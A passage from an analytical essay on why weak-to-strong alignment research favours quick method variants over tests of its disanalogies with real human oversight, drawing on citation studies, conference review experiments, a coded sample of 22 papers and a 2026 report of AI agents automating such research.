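Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical researchers try something new and what they gain from it. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals once an article had mentioned both. Of the links in articles published between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% were already in the network, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These figures come from the 2013 preprint; the *American Sociological Review* published the study in 2015.

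These shares hardly changed, although the ratio of unexplored to known links rose from 22 to 188. Many of the unexplored links would be worthless, but the researchers conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of the new opportunities.

Articles with only repeated links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link between known chemicals and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. A scientist who cared only about expected citations would be indifferent between the safest and the riskiest project when

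$$p_{\text{risky}} \times 12.90 = p_{\text{safe}} \times 8.38, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{risky}}}{p_{\text{safe}}} = 0.65$$

where $p$ is the chance that the project leads to a publication. If a safe project has an 80% chance, the riskiest kind needs at least 52% to be worth trying. For a new link between known chemicals the ratio is 0.76, so the project needs about 61%.

Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects do this well, and conclude that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk. This is a judgement, because projects that failed left no article to count. Failure may also be less damaging in machine learning, where a group can post an unsuccessful experiment as a preprint and still get some credit. The calculation also doesn't include how long each project takes. If risky projects are slower, including time would make them look worse.

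Some scientists take the risk anyway. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical authors. PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015) quotes Foster as saying that innovators "are playing for posterity," which is a poor plan for a PhD student who needs a job in two years.

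Recognition for unusual work can also come late. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016; published in *Research Policy* in 2017) examined 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Only 11% of articles met this definition. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% over 14 years, or about a 1.4% chance if an ordinary article had a 1% chance. However, these highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years, and became more likely only from the fourth year.

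Every follow-up to the December 2023 paper was less than three years old in October 2026. If citations to weak-to-strong papers follow the same pattern, a low early citation count for a disanalogy test is a poor predictor of its eventual influence. But hiring committees and grant panels will often judge its author within three years of its publication.

### Reviewers and novelty

Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel articles appeared in journals with an impact factor 18% lower than that of comparable articles. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of recent citations to its articles.) They suggest that leading journals make it harder to publish novel work. The difference could also arise if researchers doing unusual work preferred specialist journals, and the data cover only published articles, so they don't show whose work was rejected. The novelty measure would also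 miss the difference between variant papers and most disanalogy tests, because both cite the same few machine learning conferences and would probably count as conventional.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to testing reviewers directly. For this experiment, the researchers ran part of a grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals on a group of related diseases and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 evaluators, who gave 2,130 scores out of 10 in total. Neither side knew the other's identity. Evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose expertise was furthest away. Because of the random assignment, this difference reflects the effect of expertise.

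The result on novelty is weaker evidence because novelty can't be assigned at random. The researchers measured it by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points once they controlled for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as the number of figures. Without these controls, the drop was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty.

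Boudreau and colleagues argue that hidden differences in quality are an unlikely explanation for the novelty penalty, because adding controls generally made the estimate more negative. But they had the control variables for only 689 scores, which is roughly 49 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. Novelty is a property of the proposal, so those 49 or so cases are all the model has for separating its effect from those of many topics and other features, and the size of the penalty is very uncertain. They also accept that novel proposals might be worse on average. Their 2012 working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, expressed the penalty as 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty, and attributed only a minority of it to doubts about feasibility.

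The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty. A disanalogy test that changes one feature of a familiar experiment probably belongs in that lower range, where a little novelty might help. These evaluators also judged only ideas, while conference reviewers see finished results, so doubts about an unfamiliar idea should matter less once someone has made it work.

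In contrast, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied submissions to 49 journals and found that the journals were more likely to accept novel manuscripts. However, *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, links novelty to slower handling by journals. This delay should not occur at machine learning conferences, which decide on all submissions by a fixed date.

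Reviewers might treat critiques differently from new methods. Disanalogy tests can look more like critiques, since they can show that a well-known result depends on an unrealistic assumption. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences accept some flawed or misleading papers and have no robust way to correct them. They propose a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own review principles, and illustrate it with a sample submission about a paper that ICLR, a leading conference, chose for an oral presentation in 2025.

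Such a track would give disanalogy tests with negative results an obvious venue. It might suit the others less well. Yao and colleagues, for example, explained when weak-to-strong training works and did not set out to refute anyone. The proposal also assumes that critical work lacks a good outlet, but it does not measure how often reviewers reject such work.

### Chance in conference decisions

Two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, measured how much acceptance depends on which reviewers a paper gets. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger one, from 2021. The organisers sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when authors saw their first reviews, the committees disagreed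 on whether to accept 203, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on 35.1%.

In 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other. The figure was 49.5% in the 2014 experiment, which covered 166 papers. A paper rejected by one committee in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. The committees agreed least on which papers to choose for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common.

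Decisions were still far from random, since the two committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.59. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise from ICLR review records from 2017 to 2025. Its simulation for 2021 gives about the same rate of disagreement in the setting that best matches the NeurIPS experiment.

Unlike the studies of grants and journals, these experiments apply directly to the conferences where machine learning researchers publish. They measured how much acceptance depends on chance and did not compare types of paper, so they don't show whether reviewers prefer variants. But chance affects which projects make sense. A student could safely spend most of a year on one excellent paper if the best work were certain to get in. Since even a paper good enough to be accepted once has only an even chance the second time, several submissions are safer than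 one.

### Papers per year

Suppose a variant paper takes 4 months and a disanalogy test takes 9, and conferences accept both 35% of the time. A student who works on one project at a time can expect

$$\frac{12}{4} \times 0.35 = 1.05 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{12}{9} \times 0.35 \approx 0.47$$

accepted papers a year. The student who writes variants publishes more than twice as much, although the reviewers treat both kinds of paper identically.

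Over three years the difference in risk is even larger than the difference in the average.

| Three years of work | Projects | Expected papers | Chance of no paper | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant papers | 9 | 3.15 | 2% | 66% |
| Disanalogy tests | 4 | 1.40 | 18% | 13% |

A student who needs three papers for a thesis would be taking a serious gamble with the tests.

The 35% acceptance rate is an assumption, and it is higher than NeurIPS's 2021 rate of 25.6%. A lower rate reduces both totals but leaves their ratio at 2.25. Resubmission narrows the gap a little. If authors resubmit each rejected paper up to twice and spend a month on each resubmission, the totals become about 1.7 and 0.9 papers a year.

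The two choices would produce equal numbers of papers if conferences accepted either 79% of disanalogy tests or only 16% of variants. Greater influence could also make up for publishing fewer tests, but each test would have to be worth 2.25 variants to its author. In the biomedical study, the most innovative articles received only 1.54 times as many citations as the safest ones.

The result depends heavily on the two durations. Four months for a variant is close to the median project length of 123 days in Hao and colleagues' survey. The nine months for a test has no such support. Designing a new condition, checking that it works as intended and explaining it to reviewers plausibly takes longer than changing a loss function, but a simple test, such as Jeon and colleagues' on unfamiliar data, might take no longer than a variant. At six months each, tests would yield 0.70 papers a year. Some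 tests will also produce nothing worth submitting. If one in five did, the nine-month estimate of 0.47 papers a year would fall to 0.37.

The model also gives a baseline for the published record. If half the students only wrote variants and the other half only ran tests, variants would still make up 69% of accepted papers because they take less time. A much larger share would mean that other factors also contributed, such as students choosing variants for the reasons in the table or reviewers rejecting tests.

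### Four explanations for a surplus of variants

A literature made up mostly of variants has four possible explanations: slow work, reviewers who prefer new methods, funders who ask for them, and authors who already had the skills and interests to produce them. These explanations lead to partly different predictions.

| Explanation | Papers submitted | Acceptance of tests compared with variants | Other signs |
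|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer bias | Fewer tests, if authors expect the bias | Lower for papers of similar quality | Reviewers fault tests for lacking a new method |
| Slower work | Fewer tests | About the same | More tests from researchers with secure jobs or long contracts |
| Funders' priorities | Mix follows the calls for proposals | About the same | Mix changes after a call that asks for tests, and differs between funded and unfunded groups |
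| Prior skills and interests | Mix follows authors' earlier work | About the same | Specialists in noisy labels write variants even without deadlines or grants |

Acceptance rates can mislead as a measure of reviewer bias against papers that test assumptions. Researchers who expect harsh reviews may submit only their best tests, so these could be accepted as often as ordinary variants even if reviewers are biased. A lower acceptance rate for tests would not prove bias either, because groups new to this kind of work may do it less well. The clearest evidence would come from giving reviewers two versions of the same paper, one presented as a new method and the other as a test of an assumption.

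There are also too few disanalogy tests to compare acceptance rates reliably. If conferences accepted 35% of variants and 25% of tests, a researcher would need about 330 submissions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the previous section describes only a handful of disanalogy tests. The reviews themselves may be more informative, because a single review can show whether the reviewer wanted a new method.

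A bias of that size would also matter less than the assumed difference in speed. If variants and tests took equally long, accepting 35% of variants and 25% of tests would give 1.4 accepted variants for every accepted test. If acceptance rates were equal but variants took four months and tests took nine, the ratio would be 2.25.

Fujimura's interviews show that funding attracted students to a topic, but not that it steered them towards easier projects within the topic, as this explanation requires. Burns and colleagues put the disanalogies at the top of their list of open problems, so a group that followed OpenAI's stated research interests had at least as much reason to run a test as to write a variant.

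The explanation from prior skills fits Burns's view that the design's advantage is its similarity to ordinary machine learning. That similarity attracts people who already know how to train models on unreliable labels, and they naturally contribute better training methods. Someone trained in experimental psychology would be more likely to ask how human errors differ from a small model's, but has less reason to come across the problem. Several of these causes can affect the same person. For example, a student may join a group that works on noisy labels, find that a variant of the design is also the quickest project, and never consider how a reviewer would judge a disanalogy test.

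### The charge of choosing tractable problems

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a much broader accusation in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of those likely to determine whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

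Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines a newcomer who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check. She finds no way to make progress and moves to policy work. Another newcomer spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and produces a small but tangible result. He stays in the field, and funders keep supporting him. After enough rounds of this, most of the remaining researchers work on easier problems. Wentworth notes that the same selection would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones.

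He also thinks newcomers turn away by reflex when they reach the difficult part of a problem and see no starting point, then find a reason why the easier version is useful. He blames this on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, and would rather recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth mostly assumes that researchers behave this way and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His post offers possible mechanisms but no data on how common they are, and it does not discuss weak-to-strong experiments.

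A later LessWrong review of the post argued that much of the behaviour it described was people correctly choosing problems they could make progress on, since effort on even an important problem achieves nothing if nobody can make progress. The reviewer also disputed Wentworth's claims about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and objected to his guesses about what other people were thinking. The review repeated commenter Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway.

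A second reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggested another cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had promoted a theoretical approach to alignment, and when it in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach would fail.

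Tractability is a reasonable defence of weak-to-strong experiments as a whole, because they give measurable results on a problem that nobody can yet study directly. A group that chose them over a more fundamental question it had no way to start on may have chosen well. The defence is weaker for a researcher who runs another variant of the experiment when testing a disanalogy between the experiment and the real problem would cost the same. In that case, the defence works only if the test would take much more of the researcher's time.

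Wentworth's remedy also fits this narrower choice badly, because most disanalogy tests don't require a physicist's training. His selection mechanism fits better, because it only requires that one kind of project produce visible results sooner, as in the papers-per-year model. If selection is the main cause, a funder could get more disanalogy tests from researchers already in the field by paying them for nine months and not expecting a paper after four months.

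## Which papers were published and what reviewers asked for

Leading conferences published some disanalogy tests but many more new training methods. In a sample of 22 weak-to-strong papers from 2024 to 2026, 11 propose a method and 3 test a disanalogy. It is hard to tell whether reviewers caused this difference, because the sample leaves out rejected papers and studies that nobody ran. The full reviews of one accepted paper are public, and its reviewers mainly wanted comparisons with other methods and results on more tasks.

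### How the coding works

The sample covers the machine learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, along with COLM for language models, AAAI for artificial intelligence in general, and ACL for language processing. It excludes Burns and colleagues' ICML 2024 paper because it introduced the design that the others adapt.

Each paper has one code, according to the question that its main result answers:

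- **Theory:** why, or under what conditions, does a student beat its supervisor?
- **New method:** does a different way of labelling or training produce a better student?
- **New task:** does the effect also occur on another kind of problem?
- **Disanalogy test:** does a known difference from human oversight change the result?

When a paper has two main results, such as a failure and a remedy for it, the title determines its code, or the abstract does if the title doesn't settle it. For example, Jeon and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* counts as a disanalogy test because its title refers to the unfamiliar data. The abstract would suggest coding it by its remedy instead, since four of its seven sentences describe RAVEN, their new method, and only one describes the failure.

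| Conference | Theory | New method | New task | Disanalogy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAAI 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ICLR 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ICML 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| COLM 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AAAI 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ICML 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **11** | **1** | **3** |

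The sample is incomplete for every conference and contains no easy-to-hard papers. It may also undercount disanalogy tests, because almost all of its papers have "weak-to-strong" in the title, and a study of the same problem can easily have a title without that phrase. For example, Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* would count as a test but is not in the sample.

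### What the new methods change

Some variants change very little. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, exchange the roles of supervisor and student in the loss. Write $w(y)$ for the probability that the weak supervisor gives to answer $y$, and $s(y)$ for the student's. Ordinary training on the supervisor's probabilities has the same effect as minimising the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

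$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_y w(y)\,\log\frac{w(y)}{s(y)}$$

Yao and colleagues minimise the reverse divergence instead:

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_y s(y)\,\log\frac{s(y)}{w(y)}$$

The forward divergence becomes large if the student gives almost no probability to an answer that the supervisor gave a high probability, so the student has to leave some probability on all of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. The reverse divergence weights each answer by the student's own probability, so the student can drop one of the supervisor's answers with a smaller penalty. A group can switch from the forward to the reverse divergence in a few lines of code and keep its models, data and score.

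Other variants change which labels the student trusts, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does. *CW-PO* (2026) uses a small model trained on human preferences to label more examples, then uses that model's confidence in each label when training the larger one. Shi, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), improve the labels and then the questions, because filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions. They report a PGR of up to 100% on some models. PGR is noisy, so the best result among several models probably overstates the method's typical performance.

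A third approach is to improve the supervision before the student learns from it. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several weak models, which represent people with different opinions, and estimates how confident to be in each label. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses several agents in preference training. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which the conference-recording site Underline (2026) lists as an AAAI 2025 paper, uses debate. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2024), the strong model helps the weak one label the data.

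The remaining methods use the weak model's behaviour in other ways. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) transfers the effects of alignment training from a small model to a larger one and reports that the effects can grow when transferred. *Contrastive Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (ICML 2026) compares a weak model before and after alignment training to generate cleaner examples for the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (ICLR 2026) applies its method to reasoning and decision-making.

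Cui and colleagues go beyond the 2023 experiment by moving from classification to written answers, which was one of Burns and colleagues' six requests. Their paper counts as a new method, but it also brings the design closer to the real problem, so the 11 method papers aren't all small changes to a loss function.

### What the theory papers prove

Theory papers make up about a third of the sample, and they need even less computing than variants. Most explain why the effect occurs within the experiment, and two of the explanations also suggest when it might fail elsewhere.

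*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2025) attributes weak-to-strong generalization to questions that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The weak supervisor recognises the easy pattern and labels these questions correctly. The student can learn the hard pattern from the same questions and use it on others where the easy pattern is missing. If this mechanism explains most of the effect, supervision would fail for a superhuman ability that never appears alongside anything people can recognise.

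Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies Are Virtue*, analyse a simplified form of regression in which each model uses a limited set of features. Part of the weak supervisor's error, its variance, comes from the particular examples it happened to train on. The student inherits this variance in the features that both models use. In the features that only the supervisor uses, training on $N$ weak labels multiplies the variance by

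$$\frac{\dim(\mathcal{V}_s)}{N}$$

where $\dim(\mathcal{V}_s)$ is the number of dimensions in the student's feature space. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 weak labels, only 1% of this part of the variance remains. The result agrees with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more when their mistakes differ from the supervisor's. It would also imply smaller gains from a human supervisor who makes the same mistakes as the model.

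Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur gave an early theoretical account in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (NeurIPS 2024). *From Linear to Nonlinear* (NeurIPS 2025) analyses a linear image network that supervises a two-layer nonlinear one. Xue (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offers a measure that predicts trends in performance from the models' internal representations, without labels. The measure could be useful for real oversight, where nobody would have the correct answers needed to calculate PGR. The experiments cover molecular prediction and five language tasks with 52 language models.

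The last two theory papers concern refinement, in which the strong model sees examples with weak labels and then writes new labels itself. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, from ICLR 2025, proves that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits and that refinement overcomes them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, from COLM 2025, proves under broader assumptions that refinement has its own error.

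That proof assumes that every answer depends on a hidden concept, such as the kind of task the model thinks it is doing. The pretrained model and its ideally aligned version give the same answers once the concept is fixed, but they choose between concepts differently. If $k$ is the concept, the refined labels follow

$$q_{\text{re}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x, k)$ is the strong model's probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ under concept $k$, and $\hat{q}(k \mid x)$ is how likely the strong model is to infer that concept from the weak labels. Suppose the aligned model would always use one concept, but the weak labels lead the strong model to infer it only 90% of the time. A tenth of the refined labels then come from the wrong concept, and relabelling more questions in the same way leaves that share unchanged. *Limitations of refinement methods*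 also describes a procedure without this error but regards it as an idealisation that may be impractical.

This paper counts as theory because it compares methods within the design and does not address whether the design resembles human oversight. It is still relevant to the charge against conferences because a leading venue accepted its largely negative result about two popular kinds of method.

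### Disanalogy tests at main conferences

Main conferences accepted all three tests in the sample. In 2025, ICLR published Yang and colleagues' study of conflicting goals, and NeurIPS accepted Jeon and colleagues' paper for its main track. ICLR published Liu and colleagues' work on spurious correlations in 2026. A strong version of the incentive claim, that leading conferences will not accept such papers, is therefore wrong.

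However, each of the three papers also tries a remedy for the problem it reports. The authors may have expected reviewers to want a solution, or they may have looked for one because it was the natural next step, so the pattern is only weak evidence of reviewer bias.

The deception study and the reverse-divergence paper can be compared more closely because they share four authors. Yang and Yankai Lin, both at Renmin University of China, wrote the June 2024 version of the deception study with three co-authors at Tencent. The ICLR version added Wei Yao, Yong Liu and Ji-Rong Wen. Yang, Yao, Lin and Liu also wrote the reverse-divergence paper with Ziqiao Wang.

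ICLR accepted the disanalogy test for its main programme. The variant appeared in Findings, the ACL series for papers that reviewers judge sound but the main conference does not select. The test gave these researchers the more prestigious publication, but one pair of papers can't establish a general rule, particularly when chance affects so many acceptance decisions.

Yao, Liu and Wang later worked on Yao and colleagues' 2026 study of pretraining checkpoints. Maria Brbic's laboratory at EPFL, a Swiss university, likewise produced both Jeon and colleagues' test and *CW-PO*. So some researchers both write variants and test assumptions. This counts against a simple version of the prior-skills explanation, since researchers who can do both must have other reasons for choosing one.

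### How much depends on the borderline cases

Six papers could reasonably have another code.

| Paper | Code | Alternative | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Disanalogy test | New method | Most of the abstract is about RAVEN |
| Liu and colleagues | Disanalogy test | Theory or new method | Proves when the effect fails, then proposes a remedy |
| *A transfer learning framework* | Theory | New method | Also develops and tries out refinement |
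| *Limitations of refinement methods* | Theory | Disanalogy test, on a broad definition | Shows where standard approaches fail |
| Cui and colleagues | New method | New task | Extends the design to written answers |
| Multi-capability paper | New task | New method | Trains one student on several abilities |

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) is the only new-task paper in the sample.

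Recoding the first two papers makes the largest difference. Under the papers-per-year model, if equal numbers of students worked on variants and tests and reviewers had no preference, 69% of the accepted papers of these two kinds would be variants. The sample has 12 variants (the new methods and the new task) and 3 tests, so 80% are variants. If each paper independently had a 69% chance of being a variant, 12 or more out of 15 would be variants about 27% of the time. The difference in working speed alone could therefore explain the observed share.

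If the papers by Jeon and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are recoded as new methods, there are 14 variants and 1 test. The same model would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 3% of the time, so something other than speed would probably be involved. Recoding two papers is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. The calculation also overstates how much the data can show, because it treats an incomplete sample as random and assumes that a test takes nine months.

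### Papers at workshops

Ye and colleagues' pilot study appeared at a workshop on human-AI alignment during ICLR 2025, where the organisers chose it for a talk. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually with lighter review. According to its abstract, the disanalogies motivated the work, so the study looks like a disanalogy test that failed to reach a main conference.

This study is a poor example because its main result is that weak-to-strong generalization also occurs on safety, toxicity and legal tasks, which makes it a new-task paper under the coding rule. Its models were also very small, and researchers often choose workshops for pilot studies. The code for this study and for *Failure Trajectories* is in the same GitHub account, so at least one person involved went from a workshop paper motivated by the disanalogies to a new method at ICLR's main conference. That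 could reflect an incentive to write method papers, or just normal progress from a pilot to a larger project.

New methods also appear at workshops. Shi and colleagues presented their paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop before ACL published it, and the sample counts it once. *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, which proposes another method for reducing overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes, appeared at an ICML workshop.

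### Three reviews of one paper

Li and colleagues posted the reviews of their AAAI 2025 paper. In their method, the strong model writes a fast-and-frugal tree for each example, which is a short decision tree that applies one principle at a time. The weak model then uses the most informative parts of the tree to decide which of two replies is better. Li and colleagues consider this safer than letting the strong model correct the labels, because the weak model makes the final decision.

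Two reviewers gave the paper a final score of 6, marginally above the acceptance threshold, and the third gave it a 5, marginally below. AAAI accepted it as a poster in its alignment track.

| What reviewers raised | Reviews (of 3) |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other methods | 2 |
| Earlier work the paper had not discussed | 2 |
| More kinds of task | 2 |
| Closer study of the labels or trees | 2 |
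| A simpler method | 1 |
| Realism of the analogy | 1 |
| Larger models | 0 |
| More novelty | 0 |

One reviewer first recommended rejection, partly because the paper lacked a comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. The authors added three chain-of-thought baselines, whose label quality averaged between 55.9 and 57.2 across six datasets, compared with 66.3 for the trees. The reviewer then raised the score to 6.

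The same reviewer questioned the experiment's realism. Li and colleagues instruct the strong model to follow the right principles, so the experiment assumes that it is trying to help. In some other oversight experiments, the strong model argues for the correct or incorrect answer at random, because a future model might try to mislead its supervisor. The reviewer said the paper's approach was "breaking an important analogy with future systems" but added, "I think this is fine", provided the authors acknowledged the problem. Li and colleagues replied that they would work on more faithful trees in future.

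A missing baseline could have led to the paper's rejection, but the authors only had to acknowledge that a test of realism was missing. Such a test would have provided evidence about a disanalogy, and it might have taken as little work as adding a baseline. The authors could have had the strong model write some trees in favour of the wrong reply and counted how often these misled the weak model, without training anything new.

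The reviewer also suggested that earlier methods failed because the student was "mimicking errors in the weak supervision signal", a simpler explanation than the authors' view that the strong models did not understand human values. In reply, the authors replaced the strong model with an aligned version and found 1.6% fewer risky corrections on average. This suggests that alignment made a small difference, but it does not test whether imitation explains the rest of the failure.

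A second reviewer wanted a comparison with scalable oversight and more varied tasks, and pointed to the benchmarks that OpenAI had released with its code. The authors answered that OpenAI had also turned every dataset into a two-way choice. The reviewer and the authors both used OpenAI's 2023 experiment as the standard, much as the cancer researchers Fujimura studied relied on a shared package. Authors who tested an unusual condition, such as labels from hurried people, would have no such precedent to cite in their defense.

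The authors also added a debate baseline, which averaged 50.5. If these scores are accuracies on a choice between two replies, debate did about as well as guessing. The baseline may have been poorly set up, and the authors had at most nine days to work on it, since the reviews are dated 20 to 26 November 2024 and the reply 29 November. Weak-to-strong experiments are quick to run, which makes requests like these easy to meet but also encourages comparisons that nobody has time to check.

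Three reviews of one accepted method paper can't show how often reviewers in general make each request, and they provide no direct evidence of how reviewers treat disanalogy tests.

### What ICML asks its reviewers to judge

ICML (2025) asks reviewers to assess whether clear evidence supports a paper's claims, whether the experiments are sound, and how the work relates to earlier findings. These instructions don't show whether reviewers follow them. A paper doesn't need a new method to do well on these questions. A reviewer could use the first question to challenge a paper that claims progress on supervising superhuman models but tests only a new loss.

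ICML reviewers assess originality under "other strengths and weaknesses". ICML encourages them to take a broad view of it and gives three examples: a creative combination of existing ideas, application to a new domain, and "removing restrictive assumptions from prior theoretical results". Variants fit the first two easily. Liu and colleagues' proof fits the third because it drops the assumption that the supervisor's and student's data contain the same share of exceptions. None of the examples covers an experiment that checks an assumption, although the list does not exclude it.

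Under the form's instructions, reviewers should also ask authors questions mainly when the answers could change their evaluation. In 2025, authors and reviewers had two weeks for responses and discussion, from 25 March to 8 April. That is enough time to add a baseline to a weak-to-strong paper, since a 42-run study takes little more than a day on one GPU, but not enough to design a new condition, recruit people to label data and repeat the experiment. Reviewers who want an answer before the deadline therefore have a practical reason to ask for baselines, even if they care more about realism.

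### Rejected and unsubmitted work

A count of published papers can't give an acceptance rate for disanalogy tests because it omits rejected submissions. The single test from ICLR 2025 in the sample might have been the only one submitted, which would be a 100% acceptance rate, or one of ten, which would be 10%.

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, a compilation of conference statistics, gives a base rate for all subjects. ICLR received 11,672 submissions and accepted 3,703, or 32%. Authors withdrew 2,993 papers, and the organisers rejected 148 without full review. Among papers that stayed in until a final decision, the rate was 43%. (The listed outcomes add up to 83 more than the stated total, which barely affects these percentages.)

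The sample contains seven weak-to-strong papers from that conference. If papers in this area were accepted at the overall rate of 32%, about 22 would have been submitted, and 15 would be missing from the published record. This is only an illustration, because weak-to-strong papers may have done better or worse than average. But the missing papers could easily outnumber the published ones, and estimating reviewer bias would require knowing their mix of variants and tests.

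ICML publishes reviews for all accepted papers but for rejected ones only if the authors agree, so a search of its public reviews would miss many cases in which a reviewer recommended rejecting a disanalogy test. ICLR's public records are more useful because they include rejected and withdrawn papers. Someone could collect every weak-to-strong submission to ICLR, have two people label each one as a variant or a disanalogy test without seeing the decision, and then compare what reviewers asked of each group.

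The counts leave out preprints. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) both propose methods. In the second, the weak model suggests how to revise an answer instead of supplying a label, on the grounds that giving useful criticism is easier than solving the problem. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues) studies cases where the student is confidently wrong on questions outside its supervisor's knowledge. This is closer to a disanalogy test, as is Yao and colleagues' pretraining study. The preprints by Yao and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues both date from May 2026, too recent for the lack of a conference version to mean anything.

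Studies that researchers considered but abandoned don't appear even as preprints. If students avoid disanalogy tests because they expect poor reviews or can't spare nine months, they make that choice before submitting a paper. Interviewers or surveyors could ask researchers which projects they dropped and why, much as Fujimura asked cancer researchers how they chose their problems.

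## What happened when AI agents did the research

In April 2026, AI agents at Anthropic did the kind of work that goes into a variant paper, searching for training methods that raised performance gap recovered (PGR) in a fixed weak-to-strong experiment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on one task, where the best result from two human researchers was 0.23. But one of the agents' methods produced no measurable gain when the team tried it on a production model. In another 2026 trial, agents wrote two papers on open-ended research questions, and expert graders rejected both.

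### Why Anthropic chose this problem

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could take over well-specified alignment research, leaving people more time for vaguer and riskier projects. They chose weak-to-strong supervision because a program can score any method an agent invents by its PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" for this reason.

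The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open-weight models with half a billion and 4 billion parameters. Their performance differed widely, the weak model did better than guessing, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. A university group would choose a pair of models for much the same reasons.

In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chat replies. This resembles the reward-modelling task on which Burns and colleagues almost never got a PGR above 20%. The test combined new examples from the training datasets with examples from two other datasets.

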